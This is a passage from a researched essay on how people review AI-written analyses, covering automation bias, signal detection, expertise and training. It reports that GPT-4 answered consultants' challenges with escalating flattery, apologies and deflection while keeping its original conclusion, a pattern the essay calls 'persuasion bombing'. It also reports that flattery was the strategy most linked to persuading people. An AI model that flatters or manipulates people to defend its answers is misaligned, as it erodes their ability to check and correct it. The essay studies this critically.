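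Their wording is rightly tentative. Four human experts set the benchmark for which screening decisions were mistakes, and experts are most likely to disagree or be wrong about unconventional ideas. Nobody has observed what the rejected proposals would have achieved. The pattern is still plausible, because it is easy to write a reasonable-sounding case against an idea that doesn't fit the usual criteria. The choice between the two brands has the same asymmetry. If the company backs North and North disappoints, the board will see it in the accounts, but the growth South would have had with the money won't appear anywhere.

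#### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Reasons are supposed to persuade people, so greater agreement alone isn't evidence of a problem. A screener who learns from the AI's rationale that a proposal has no distribution plan should agree with the AI more. A fairer test is to give people relevant information that the AI lacks and see whether its reasoning makes them use that information less.

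In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play the part of hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted whether each of 40 candidates should be hired, earning $0.075 for every correct decision. For each candidate, they made a decision on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

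A formula determined the right answers from three ratings, weighting education by 1, experience by 1.2 and "personality fit" by 1.5. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw only education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw personality fit, the most important rating, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. One group saw no reasoning from the AI, another saw a brief explanation and another saw a long one.

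| | No reasoning | Brief | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Once they had the extra rating, all three groups agreed with the AI less often and became more accurate. But participants who saw the AI's reasoning kept more of its recommendations and gained less from the extra rating. This happened even though they had already committed to an opinion of their own and didn't believe that the AI had seen everything.

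The effect is small: participants who saw the long reasoning agreed with the AI on about one more candidate in 20 than those who saw none. The smaller gain in accuracy may have a second cause. Chen and colleagues measure the gain from the first 20 candidates to the last 20, and they say that displayed reasoning modestly improved accuracy while the AI and the participants had the same information. A group that starts higher has less room to improve, so neglected knowledge may not explain all of the 3.2-point gap. This objection doesn't apply to the agreement rates, which also suggest that participants neglected their knowledge.

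An analyst is in this position whenever she knows something that isn't in the files. If North's sales manager had told her about the $9m order over lunch instead of in an interview, no AI could have taken it into account. She would have to raise it herself, against two pages of orderly reasoning that don't include it.

#### Tidier reasoning

Better presentation of the AI's reasoning doesn't necessarily make its mistakes easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats, some with a planted mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants preferred the formats that set out a plan first or broke the problem into smaller questions, but they were better at finding mistakes in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they raised more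 false alarms about correct solutions, and some reported high trust and little willingness to check.

A business memo, with its headings and numbered options, looks more like the formats that people preferred. But the planted mistakes were all in the text, so the study can't show whether any format helps readers notice something missing.

The reasoning an AI displays may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) review evidence for this in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, and point out that users often see only a summary of the displayed steps. They argue that the steps still look like a person thinking something through, which makes the model seem like something whose judgment one could adopt. They did not run an experiment of their own. If they are right, an analyst who reads the AI's reasoning to learn why it chose North may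 find only a good case for North, and not the reason the AI chose it.

### Questions that bring more argument

Someone who has doubts can raise them with the AI. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (MIT Sloan School of Management) describes a study of what happened when 72 BCG consultants did this. They used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, one of whom also led the earlier consulting experiment, logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant.

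Many of the prompts asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify what it had suggested. The researchers sorted the persuasive tactics in its replies into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- Appeals to credibility included apologising for an error while making it sound minor, and displaying calculations.
- Appeals to logic included data comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion.
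- Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant, repeating her language and writing "we".

The researchers also describe how GPT-4's replies changed as a consultant persisted. At first, the replies gave more statistics and information to support its recommendation. If she pushed further, they contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If she still wasn't satisfied, they combined a wider range of appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

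If the analyst asks the AI whether it is sure about North, it might call this an excellent question, repeat that North grew four times as fast as South, and add a paragraph on momentum. She would then have more text in favour of North and feel that she had challenged the answer.

The study was observational, and the recommendations that consultants challenged were not chosen at random. It can show that GPT-4 often responded to questions with more argument, and what that argument looked like, but not that the questions caused the escalation, because longer conversations may contain more of everything. It also can't establish that the argument changed anyone's mind, since a consultant who would have accepted the recommendation anyway would have received the same replies.

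The coding also doesn't separate persuasion from a justified defence. A competent colleague who is right will answer "why?" with figures and calculations too, and the researchers would have to count that as an appeal to logic. One of their examples of deflecting responsibility is a reply in which GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and said that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data, which was an evasion only if she had. To tell the two apart, they would have to compare how GPT-4 responds to the same challenge when it is right and when it is wrong. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", a far broader claim than one case with one old model can support.

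Other results suggest that questions can work. The models in Okumura's experiment usually raised a specific doubt about their own advice when he asked them to reconsider it in terms of cause and effect. His request told them what kind of flaw to look for. An AI can answer a general question like "Are you sure?" by repeating its case. If she thought to ask whether any of North's sales came from orders that won't recur, the question would send the AI back to the interviews.

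There is better evidence that an AI can persuade people by arguing for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. These conversations changed people's answers substantially more often than a bare hint such as "The correct answer is A". The model was more persuasive when defending correct answers than wrong ones only if participants had been confident in their initial answers. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with persuasion, though the researchers didn't vary it at random.

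The model had instructions to argue, so this experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant defends a mistake. Together with the consultants' conversations, though, its results give more reason to worry when an assistant does defend one.

### When following the AI is the better bet

Endorsing a wrong answer can result from a good policy, so these results don't necessarily show human weakness. If an AI gets 90 memos in 100 right and an analyst working alone gets 70 right, she does better by always following the AI, even though she will sign ten bad memos. A researcher who tested her on only those ten would find that she accepted every mistake, but would not see that following the AI gave her 20 more sound memos than working alone.

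To get more than 90% right, she has to overrule the AI selectively. If she corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and rejects a share *r* of its sound memos, the share she gets right is 0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.1*c*. This exceeds 90% only when *c* is more than nine times *r*. An analyst who corrects half of the AI's mistakes exceeds 90% only if she rejects fewer than about 5.6% of its sound memos.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the people who received pay and feedback were the best at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. When they consulted it, they rejected 7.8% of its right answers and replaced 37.1% of its wrong ones with the right answer. The chatbot was right half the time, so they scored about 65% on those puzzles, compared with 50% for following it blindly. If they had treated a 90% accurate chatbot the same way, they would have scored about 87%, compared with 90% for following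 it blindly.

#### Which experiments this excuses

By this argument, much of what participants did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment is excusable. They had no feedback, so they couldn't know that the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and they weren't good at the puzzles themselves. Even so, the chatbot raised their average accuracy from 46% to about 51% (the midpoint of 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong). By the same arithmetic, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave also write that surrender isn't inherently irrational. People who got feedback had less of an excuse, because they solved 64% of the puzzles without AI and could see the chatbot's mistakes as they went, although seven puzzles gave them little time to learn.

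Marcoccia and colleagues say their design rules out sensible delegation because the AI was almost always wrong. But whether trusting a source is sensible depends on what a person can know about it, and the participants didn't know the researchers had picked questions this AI gets wrong. When the researchers tried the same questions on several leading models, the models often got all but the hardest one right. Someone used to those models had decent grounds for believing a chatbot about the colour of a football shirt. But that experience didn't justify near-certainty about every obscure detail, so the disappearance of "I don't know" answers is harder to excuse.

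The hiring experiment is harder still to explain as reasonable deference. Participants knew that the AI lacked the most important rating, and those who saw its reasoning adjusted for this less well than those who didn't. The reasoning contained nothing about the missing rating, so it gave them no grounds for adjusting less. It might have reassured them that the AI had handled the other two ratings well, but that reassurance applied equally before they had information the AI lacked. In the MIT Solve experiment, following a good AI's recommendations could have been reasonable. Following them more closely because they came with a rationale is reasonable only if it improves decisions, which it apparently didn't. The study of persuasion bombing isn't evidence about whether deference is reasonable, because those consultants were checking the AI and not simply deferring to it.

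#### Knowing that the AI is right 90% of the time

The excuse also requires the analyst to have some idea of how reliable the AI is. Lack and colleagues cite the philosopher Zagzebski's theory that someone is an authority for you if you reasonably judge that she would reach a more accurate conclusion than you would alone. On the strictest version, her judgment then replaces your own weighing of the evidence. The theory is a respectable defence of patients who follow their doctors. Lack and colleagues compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner soon learns whether to believe the prediction, because she sees when the cycle ends.

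Jones and colleagues tested how feedback affects an assistant's ability to persuade people. Some participants had an assistant that was always right in the early conversations, and others had one that was always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is no real difference. Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start, rather than building up trust gradually, and stopped only when they saw that it was wrong.

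The questions were so hard that people in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, about the same as tossing a coin, so they had little to lose by taking anyone's advice. Still, people who can't learn which assistant is misleading them aren't basing their trust on its reliability. They will do well if the AI is right 90% of the time, but they would follow it just the same if it weren't.

An AI's average accuracy, even when measured correctly, can mislead an analyst about when to rely on it. Suppose that 80 of 100 memos are routine and the AI gets 98% of them right. The other 20 involve interviews that change the meaning of the figures, and the AI gets 58% of those right, so its overall score is 90%. An analyst who is right 70% of the time on both kinds should follow the AI on the routine memos and do her own reasoning on the others, which would bring the total to about 92%. She can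 benefit from this without finding the AI's mistake, but she has to notice which kind of memo she has, which requires knowing that the interviews exist and might matter.

### From puzzles and film trivia to a signed memo

The puzzles and the film questions resemble different parts of the analyst's problem. A puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, and the check takes seconds. If people accept wrong answers even there, they are unlikely to catch them reliably in a memo that takes a day to verify. The film questions test whether people recognise that they don't know, because thinking harder won't reveal the colour of a shirt in a film they barely remember. The analyst needs both skills for the North memo, first to realise that the sales table can't settle the question, and then to work out how the $9m order affects the growth rate.

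Marcoccia and colleagues expect their effect to hold regardless of subject matter. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. In these experiments, between half and nearly all of the AI's answers were wrong, which is far more than most offices would tolerate. Lower error rates could make people less watchful, since they would rarely be caught out, but their trust would also be better justified.

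Professionals should be better protected than these participants because they know their subject, can ask colleagues, and have more at stake than 10 or 20 cents. The consulting experiment suggests that this protection has limits, since the consultants had bonuses and reputations at stake and still did worse with GPT-4. Unlike the participants in the third puzzle experiment, the consultants weren't told after each answer whether it was right, and neither is the analyst. She will see North's disappointing sales a year after she signs, when the company will have several other explanations for them.

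## What distinguishes people who catch the error

Much of the research on who resists an AI's mistakes covers only cases where the AI was wrong, which can make a merely distrustful person look discerning. A reviewer who rejected every memo would catch every error but also throw away all the sound advice, so the number of errors she catches isn't enough to measure her judgment.

### Separating discernment from distrust

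Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, describes a reviewer's performance with two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong analyses that she flags. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct analyses that she flags. Suppose two reviewers, P and Q, read the same 100 analyses, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Reviewer P | Reviewer Q |
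|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses flagged | 16 of 20 (*H* = 0.8) | 16 of 20 (*H* = 0.8) |
| Right analyses flagged | 8 of 80 (*F* = 0.1) | 48 of 80 (*F* = 0.6) |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 67% | 25% |

The theory assumes that every analysis arouses some suspicion, and that the reviewer flags those that arouse more than her threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for correct analyses and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones, and the two curves overlap. The function *z* converts a share of a bell curve into the position that has that share below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0. Eighty percent of it lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, so *z*(0.8) is 0.84. Similarly, *z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *z*(0.1) is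 −1.28.

Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), the distance between the two averages. For P this is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and for Q it is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.6. A reviewer who flags right and wrong analyses equally often scores 0.

Response bias, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to flag anything, and a negative *c* means she flags readily. P is slightly reluctant to flag, while Q flags readily.

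Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments show the opposite bias to Q's. When participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Treated as a single reviewer, they have a *d′* of about 0.6 and a *c* of about 1.1. Given 100 analyses like those above, Q would reject 64 and these participants would reject about 10, yet Q and the participants are about equally good at telling right from wrong. Making Q more trusting or the participants more suspicious would change how often they reject an analysis, but wouldn't necessarily improve that ability.

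People can also flag a memo without identifying the error in it. Someone who flags the North memo because she dislikes the phrase "strong momentum" gets the same credit as someone who found the $9m order.

### When errors become rare

As AI models improve, a smaller share of their analyses should be wrong. Suppose only 2 in 100 are, and P has the same skill and threshold as before. On average she will flag 1.6 wrong analyses (80% of 2) and 9.8 correct ones (10% of 98). The share of her flags that are justified falls from 67% to 14%, and Q's falls from 25% to under 3%.

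P's colleagues used to find that her objections were usually right, but now they find that they are usually wrong. If each review takes an hour, she now spends about 63 hours reviewing for every error she catches, up from about six. She may reasonably object less as a result.

Suppose a reviewer with P's sensitivity flags a memo only when she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. If she judges the odds correctly, she would catch 66% of the errors when 20 memos in 100 are wrong, but only 22% when 2 in 100 are. The company would still be better off with the more accurate AI, because about 1.6 bad memos per 100 would get past her instead of 6.8, but it shouldn't count on her to catch most of the remaining errors.

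That rule treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed error is ten times as bad, she should flag a memo whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in eleven. She would then catch about 62% of the errors even when they are rare, but her company would have to tolerate roughly three quarters of her flags being false alarms.

The reviewer's own incentives discourage checking. She puts in the hours and bears the embarrassment, while the company bears most of the loss from a bad investment, and she may never learn which errors she missed. So she can become less motivated to check while checking is still worthwhile for the company. She could also catch a smaller share of errors if better models first stop making the mistakes that are easiest to see.

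### Trust, effort and intelligence

Some people may be better than others at catching AI errors, whatever the error rate. Shaw and Nave measured three traits that could matter. They measured trust in AI with three questions and "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, with five. Participants also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

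The table shows the results of the first experiment as changes in odds for someone who scores one standard deviation above average on a trait, which is higher than about 84% of people. A figure of 2 means the odds double, and 0.5 means they halve.

| Trait | Opening the chat | Following a wrong answer after opening it | Solving the puzzle when the available AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
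| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |

Some of these effects are large. Participants who opened the chat followed 79.8% of its wrong answers, odds of about 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 3.47 for high trust gives about 93%, and multiplying them by 0.23 for high fluid intelligence gives about 48%. The true differences are probably somewhat smaller, because the statistical model estimates changes for an individual rather than for the group average.

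But the last two columns cover only puzzles the AI got wrong, so they can't separate people who spot errors from people who distrust the AI's answers in general. People who trust AI less may also have rejected more of its right answers. The second experiment partly supports this, because a one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 2.5 when right and wrong answers were counted together. Low trust may mainly give people a lower threshold for objecting, like Q's.

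Some doubt also remains about whether trust led participants to rely on the chatbot. They answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so having just relied on the chatbot may have led them to report more trust.

People who enjoy effortful thinking seem to have avoided the AI's mistakes partly by opening the chat less often. In the first experiment, those who did open it weren't significantly better at resisting wrong answers. Not asking an AI also means going without its correct answers.

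Fluid intelligence is a more plausible source of discernment than distrust, which can lead someone to reject an answer but not to find the right one. Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and compared people who accepted a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. People one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence had 63% lower odds of accepting the wrong answer rather than solving the puzzle. For enjoyment of effortful thinking, the same difference meant 54% lower odds, a clearer benefit than in the first experiment alone.

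But being good at puzzles could explain much of this, since an intelligence test is also a set of puzzles. In the second experiment, only trust predicted whether people followed the AI; fluid intelligence and enjoyment of effortful thinking did not. The analyst also needs to know what might be wrong with a sales figure, which a two-minute test doesn't measure.

In Shaw and Nave's other pooled result, participants who scored higher on either of these two traits had a smaller gap between their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This doesn't settle the matter, because a person could have no gap either by solving every puzzle or by never opening the chat.

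### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) takes this as a sign that self-confidence can motivate people to supervise an AI actively.

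The survey measured how much effort people said they made, but not how often they caught errors or flagged sound analysis as wrong. Confident workers may have improved bad analyses, made needless changes to good ones, or overestimated how critical they were.

Self-confidence can also make people reject good advice. Koch describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence relied on the AI too little. In signal detection terms, they raised too many false alarms. Ma and colleagues found that people whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy made better use of AI, so self-confidence seems to help to the extent that it is justified.

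An AI can disturb that match. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and that the effect lasted after the AI was gone. An analyst who has just read a confidently worded memo about North may feel more certain that she understands the two brands without having learned anything about them.

Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied people solving logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. Using a language model raised scores by about 3 points over a comparison baseline, but people overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but with AI this pattern flattened or disappeared. A company that chose reviewers by asking how well they work with AI would probably learn little about which of them catch errors.

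### What expertise adds

An expert should have a better idea than a novice of what a sound analysis looks like. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

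| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled all three groups, but the very experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They also did at least as well when the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply ignoring the AI. This is better evidence of discernment than the trait studies offer.

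Experience gave only partial protection, since even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The groups were also small. Everyone saw a suggestion for every image, so the results don't show how many of them each group would have misread without one.

The radiologists also had the raw evidence in front of them. Experience might prompt a brand strategist reading the North memo to ask about one-off orders, but she would need the interviews to answer the question. Professional standing is also a poor substitute for expertise in the particular task. In the Greek experiment on grading, the AI label misled teachers, including those with postgraduate degrees, when the mark was too harsh.

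Experts may not know where an AI is weak, either. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, draw this lesson from the experiment with BCG's consultants. Someone can know a subject without knowing how a model fails at it, and those failures can change with the model's next version.

### How consultants divided the work with GPT-4

How people use an AI may matter as much as who they are. Randazzo and colleagues analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 BCG consultants, who had to recommend one of three brands from business data and interview notes. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three styles of AI use that emerged without instruction from the researchers.

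- "Cyborgs", 60% of the consultants, worked with GPT-4 at every stage. They decided what to do next but gave it much of the control over how, and they questioned its answers and asked it to check them.
- "Centaurs", 14%, decided both what to do and how. They used GPT-4 for specific help, such as explaining a method or polishing text they had written.
- "Self-automators", 27%, handed over the whole analysis and accepted the result with few changes or none.

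*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate between two years, then applied the formula in Excel. At the other extreme, self-automators typically copied all the data into one or two prompts, and 44% of them submitted the output unmodified.

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Candelon and colleagues report this ranking without percentages, but the earlier consulting experiment allows a rough estimate because it appears to have had the same participants. In that experiment, 119 consultants had GPT-4 and another 125 had GPT-4 and training. Their total of 244 matches the number in Candelon and colleagues' study, and the task and several of the researchers are also the same.

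If the centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators were in the same experiment as the consultants who had no AI, 65% of the three groups combined were right. Centaurs did best, so between about 60% and 65% of the cyborgs and self-automators together were right, which is clearly worse than the 84.5% of consultants without AI. Centaurs could have done better or worse than the consultants without AI, so their lead over the other AI users doesn't prove that carefully dividing the work with GPT-4 was better than not using it.

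The cyborgs' results suggest that effort isn't enough to catch the error. They challenged GPT-4, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its work, but its confident-sounding arguments for a wrong answer sometimes convinced them. Asking the same AI again isn't an independent check on its first answer. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that cyborgs and centaurs were about equally persuasive, so a director couldn't have told the two styles apart by reading the memos.

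The consultants chose their own working styles, so the styles may not have caused the difference in accuracy. Better analysts may have been more willing to do the analysis themselves, in which case telling a self-automator to work like a centaur might not help much. In follow-up interviews, centaurs suggested that they were partly trying to avoid becoming too reliant on AI, so they may have chosen their style because they were already cautious. The study also had only about 34 centaurs, so a few different answers could change their score noticeably.

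The brand case also measures only half of discernment, the ability to reject bad advice. GPT-4 tended to get the case wrong, so a consultant who distrusted everything it wrote would have seemed as discerning as one who could tell its good advice from its bad. Distinguishing the two would have required a second case that GPT-4 tended to get right. A centaur who insisted on his own method in that case might have reached a worse answer than a self-automator.

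### Doubting, checking and relying

A person who reads a wrong answer has to do several things to avoid the mistake. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance in a review of research relevant to AI advisors that organisations provide, such as customer-service chatbots, medical assistants and tools that answer employees' questions. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which may or may not reveal an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision.

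A person can do any of these without the others. She may doubt the North memo and sign it anyway because the meeting is in ten minutes. She may check it by recalculating the growth rates and find no error. Or she may reject it because she dislikes AI, without checking anything. If a study records only whether she signed, researchers can't tell which of these happened.

Most of the evidence has that weakness. Blanchard and colleagues' review lists 18 studies, all of which examine reliance. Six also examine verification and two examine scepticism, but none examines both. One study, by Pak and colleagues, reports sensitivity and response bias for people taking a difficult quiz with a chatbot. The review therefore provides little evidence about who verifies. It describes research on stable differences between people as limited, and it mostly covers consumer products, medicine and quizzes, not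 the work of employees who sign recommendations.

People who catch the error may differ from those who miss it in how much they know about AI. Blanchard and colleagues cite a finding that the less consumers know about AI, the more receptive they are to it, because it more often seems magical to them. The people least able to spot an error might therefore be the least inclined to look for one, although nobody has studied receptivity and reliance together.

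#### Where the first doubt comes from

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two sources of scepticism. Sometimes the answer looks odd because it contradicts itself or something the reader knows. At other times the answer looks fine, but the reader knows that answers of this kind are often wrong or that mistakes in them have serious consequences.

The North memo gives its reader no reason for the first kind of doubt. She would need the second kind, perhaps a habit of asking about one-off sales whenever a recommendation rests on a single year's growth, even when nothing in the memo seems wrong.

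The second kind is less studied. No experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review compared riskier with less risky content, so nobody knows how much more carefully people read riskier content. General suspicion of AI doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute. Spearing and colleagues (2025) made people trust AI less as a source of information, but specific AI-generated misinformation still influenced them just as much.

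#### What careful users do

Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip using a language model whose answers contained plausible false information. Blanchard and colleagues summarise how people who rarely relied on the false information differed from those who often did.

People who relied less on the model took care to understand the task and went through the material in detail. The others often skipped that first step, located information only roughly, returned to the model repeatedly and copied whole paragraphs from it. Some of them hesitated over the false information but then accepted it, so catching an error also depends on what people do when they hesitate.

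These patterns don't show what caused what. Finding a task hard may lead a person both to skim the article and to copy more text, so forcing her to read slowly might not make her understand it. The summary also doesn't report whether the careful users rejected more of the correct information. Still, the contrast fits the consultants' results, since centaurs also did the central work themselves.

Going back to the raw evidence could also help, if people check the whole folder and not just the part the AI chose. Comparing sources could help too. Kim and colleagues (2025), in a study separate from the two by other researchers named Kim, found that people relied less on a model's incorrect answers when they came with sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, whereas an explanation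 may only make an answer feel complete. But sources wouldn't expose the mistake in the North memo, because the memo could cite the sales table accurately and still be wrong.

#### Deciding before reading the AI's answer

In an interview with PsyPost, Shaw advises people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking to form their own answer first, then use AI to challenge or refine it. His experiments didn't test this. The advice is plausible because a person who has already planned an analysis can compare the AI's analysis with that plan. If the analyst had decided to read the interviews before asking for a memo, she would probably have noticed that the memo didn't mention them.

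Forming a view before seeing the AI's recommendation has limited benefits. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, everyone did this, yet participants who saw the AI's reasoning still made less use of information that only they had. If the analyst forms her first view from the sales table alone, she will choose North, and the AI's agreement will look like independent confirmation.

Deciding first could also make her stubborn. Once she has chosen South, she might reject a sound memo for North, especially if she overestimates her own judgment. Deciding first would then have changed her response bias without improving her sensitivity. To test this, researchers would have to vary whether people decide before or after reading the AI's analysis, and include some correct analyses.

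### Whether noticing the AI's part helps

The centaurs' success suggests a link between noticing that the AI did the reasoning and catching its errors, which could protect the person who signs the work. The centaurs did most of the substantive reasoning themselves and were right more often than the others. But their success doesn't show that they were more aware of how much reasoning they had left to GPT-4. A self-automator who pasted all the data into one prompt may have known that GPT-4 did the reasoning.

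None of the studies described so far measured in the same people both noticing that the AI did the reasoning and catching the error, so the link between the two is untested. A link is plausible, because an analyst who knows which steps the AI did also knows which ones to recheck.

But a person could have either ability without the other. An experienced sales director might ask about one-off orders because she always does, with no idea that an AI was involved. A new employee might remember which steps the AI did and still not understand why a large order matters. If both kinds of people are common, someone's score on one test will predict little about her score on the other.

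A company could test the same group of analysts on noticing which reasoning the AI did and on catching its errors. Each analyst would write several recommendations with an AI, then say who had done each step. The chat logs would show who did some of the steps, and observers could record decisions the analysts made away from the screen. Crediting the AI with a step it did would count as a hit, and crediting it with a step the analyst did would count as a false alarm, so analysts would get no credit for attributing everything to the AI. The analysts would then review a second set of AI analyses, some of them wrong because they left out evidence, to give each person a *d′* for catching errors.

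A third factor, such as intelligence or attentiveness, could explain a correlation between the two scores. To test whether noticing the AI's part helps, the researchers could show half the analysts an accurate list of the AI's choices before they review their own recommendations. If that group found more of the errors without rejecting more of the sound work, knowing who did the reasoning would have helped.

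## Whether catching errors can be taught or built into the work

To help analysts catch AI errors, an employer can train them, change their software, or change what they have to do before they sign off on the work. Researchers have tried all three, but most measured the quality of the finished work, and few measured whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

### Training students to reason about causes

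The analyst might have caught the error in the North memo if someone had taught her to ask why North grew and what would make the advice wrong. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues tested this kind of training on 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management at a European university.

The training was a short game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, to explain why each link should hold (the mechanism), and to name the conditions under which a claim would fail (falsifiability). They saw worked examples and received an explanation after every answer. The other students played a placebo game with the same questions but no teaching or feedback. Some classes could then use ChatGPT Edu, running GPT-4o, to work on a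 business case.

| | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo game | 249 students | 197 students |
| Causal training | 256 students | 351 students |

For the case, students wrote up to 180 words on how the university could get its more than 144,000 alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. They had 45 minutes for this according to the paper's main text, but according to the appendix they had about 45 minutes for the whole session, including the game.

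Twenty master's students scored the recommendations without knowing which group each came from. Three students rated each recommendation from 1 to 5 on how well it would raise awareness and how well it would raise usage. Under their scoring guide, plans earned higher scores for reaching alumni in several ways, such as reunion events and LinkedIn groups, and for making buying easier. A language model separately scored the reasoning.

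| | Training alone | ChatGPT alone | Extra effect of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining mechanisms | +0.55 standard deviations | No clear effect | Positive |
| Naming conditions for failure | +0.85 standard deviations | No clear effect | About +0.20 |
| Coherent logic | +0.15 standard deviations | +0.45 standard deviations | +0.48 |
| Score for awareness and usage | Slightly negative | +0.86 points | No clear effect |

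Students with neither ChatGPT nor training had an estimated score of 2.09, and ChatGPT alone raised it to about 2.95. Training changed how students reasoned, with or without ChatGPT, but didn't raise their scores.

The scores may even have discouraged the new habit. After adjusting for other features of the texts, Asirvatham and colleagues found that recommendations with more mechanisms and conditions for failure got lower marks. The raters may have disliked these details, or the students may have had less room for sales ideas in 180 words. Either way, an analyst whose director marks as these raters did would have a reason to delete the condition from "North, if last year's orders repeat".

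The case had no right answer and no planted mistake, so the experiment can't show whether training helps people catch an AI's errors. A trained analyst might write that North's orders may not repeat but never open the interviews to check.

Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a learned skill even when a capable AI is available. But these students had learned the skill minutes earlier, and the researchers told them to remember it just before they started the case. The researchers also assigned 13 whole classes, not individual students, to the four groups. Each group had only three or four classes, so ordinary differences between classes could explain some of the smaller effects.

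OpenAI has an interest in the result. Two of the paper's twelve authors work there, another did while contributing to the study, and a fourth was a paid contractor for the company. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Edu, and universities may be more willing to buy it if ChatGPT improves students' work without replacing what they have been taught. Most of the other authors are at Bocconi University or its business school. The researchers registered their plan in advance, but the paper omits the registration number to preserve anonymity, so readers can't compare the analysis with the plan.

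The choice of case probably matters more than any bias in the scoring, since the raters didn't know who had used ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that language models are well trained on marketing. If the case had been like BCG's, which GPT-4 tended to get wrong, ChatGPT might have lowered the scores and the training might have raised them.

A company could train people more directly by giving them practice memos, some sound and some wrong, and telling them after each one which kind it was. This seems worth trying, because pay and feedback together helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

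### Planning before the AI writes

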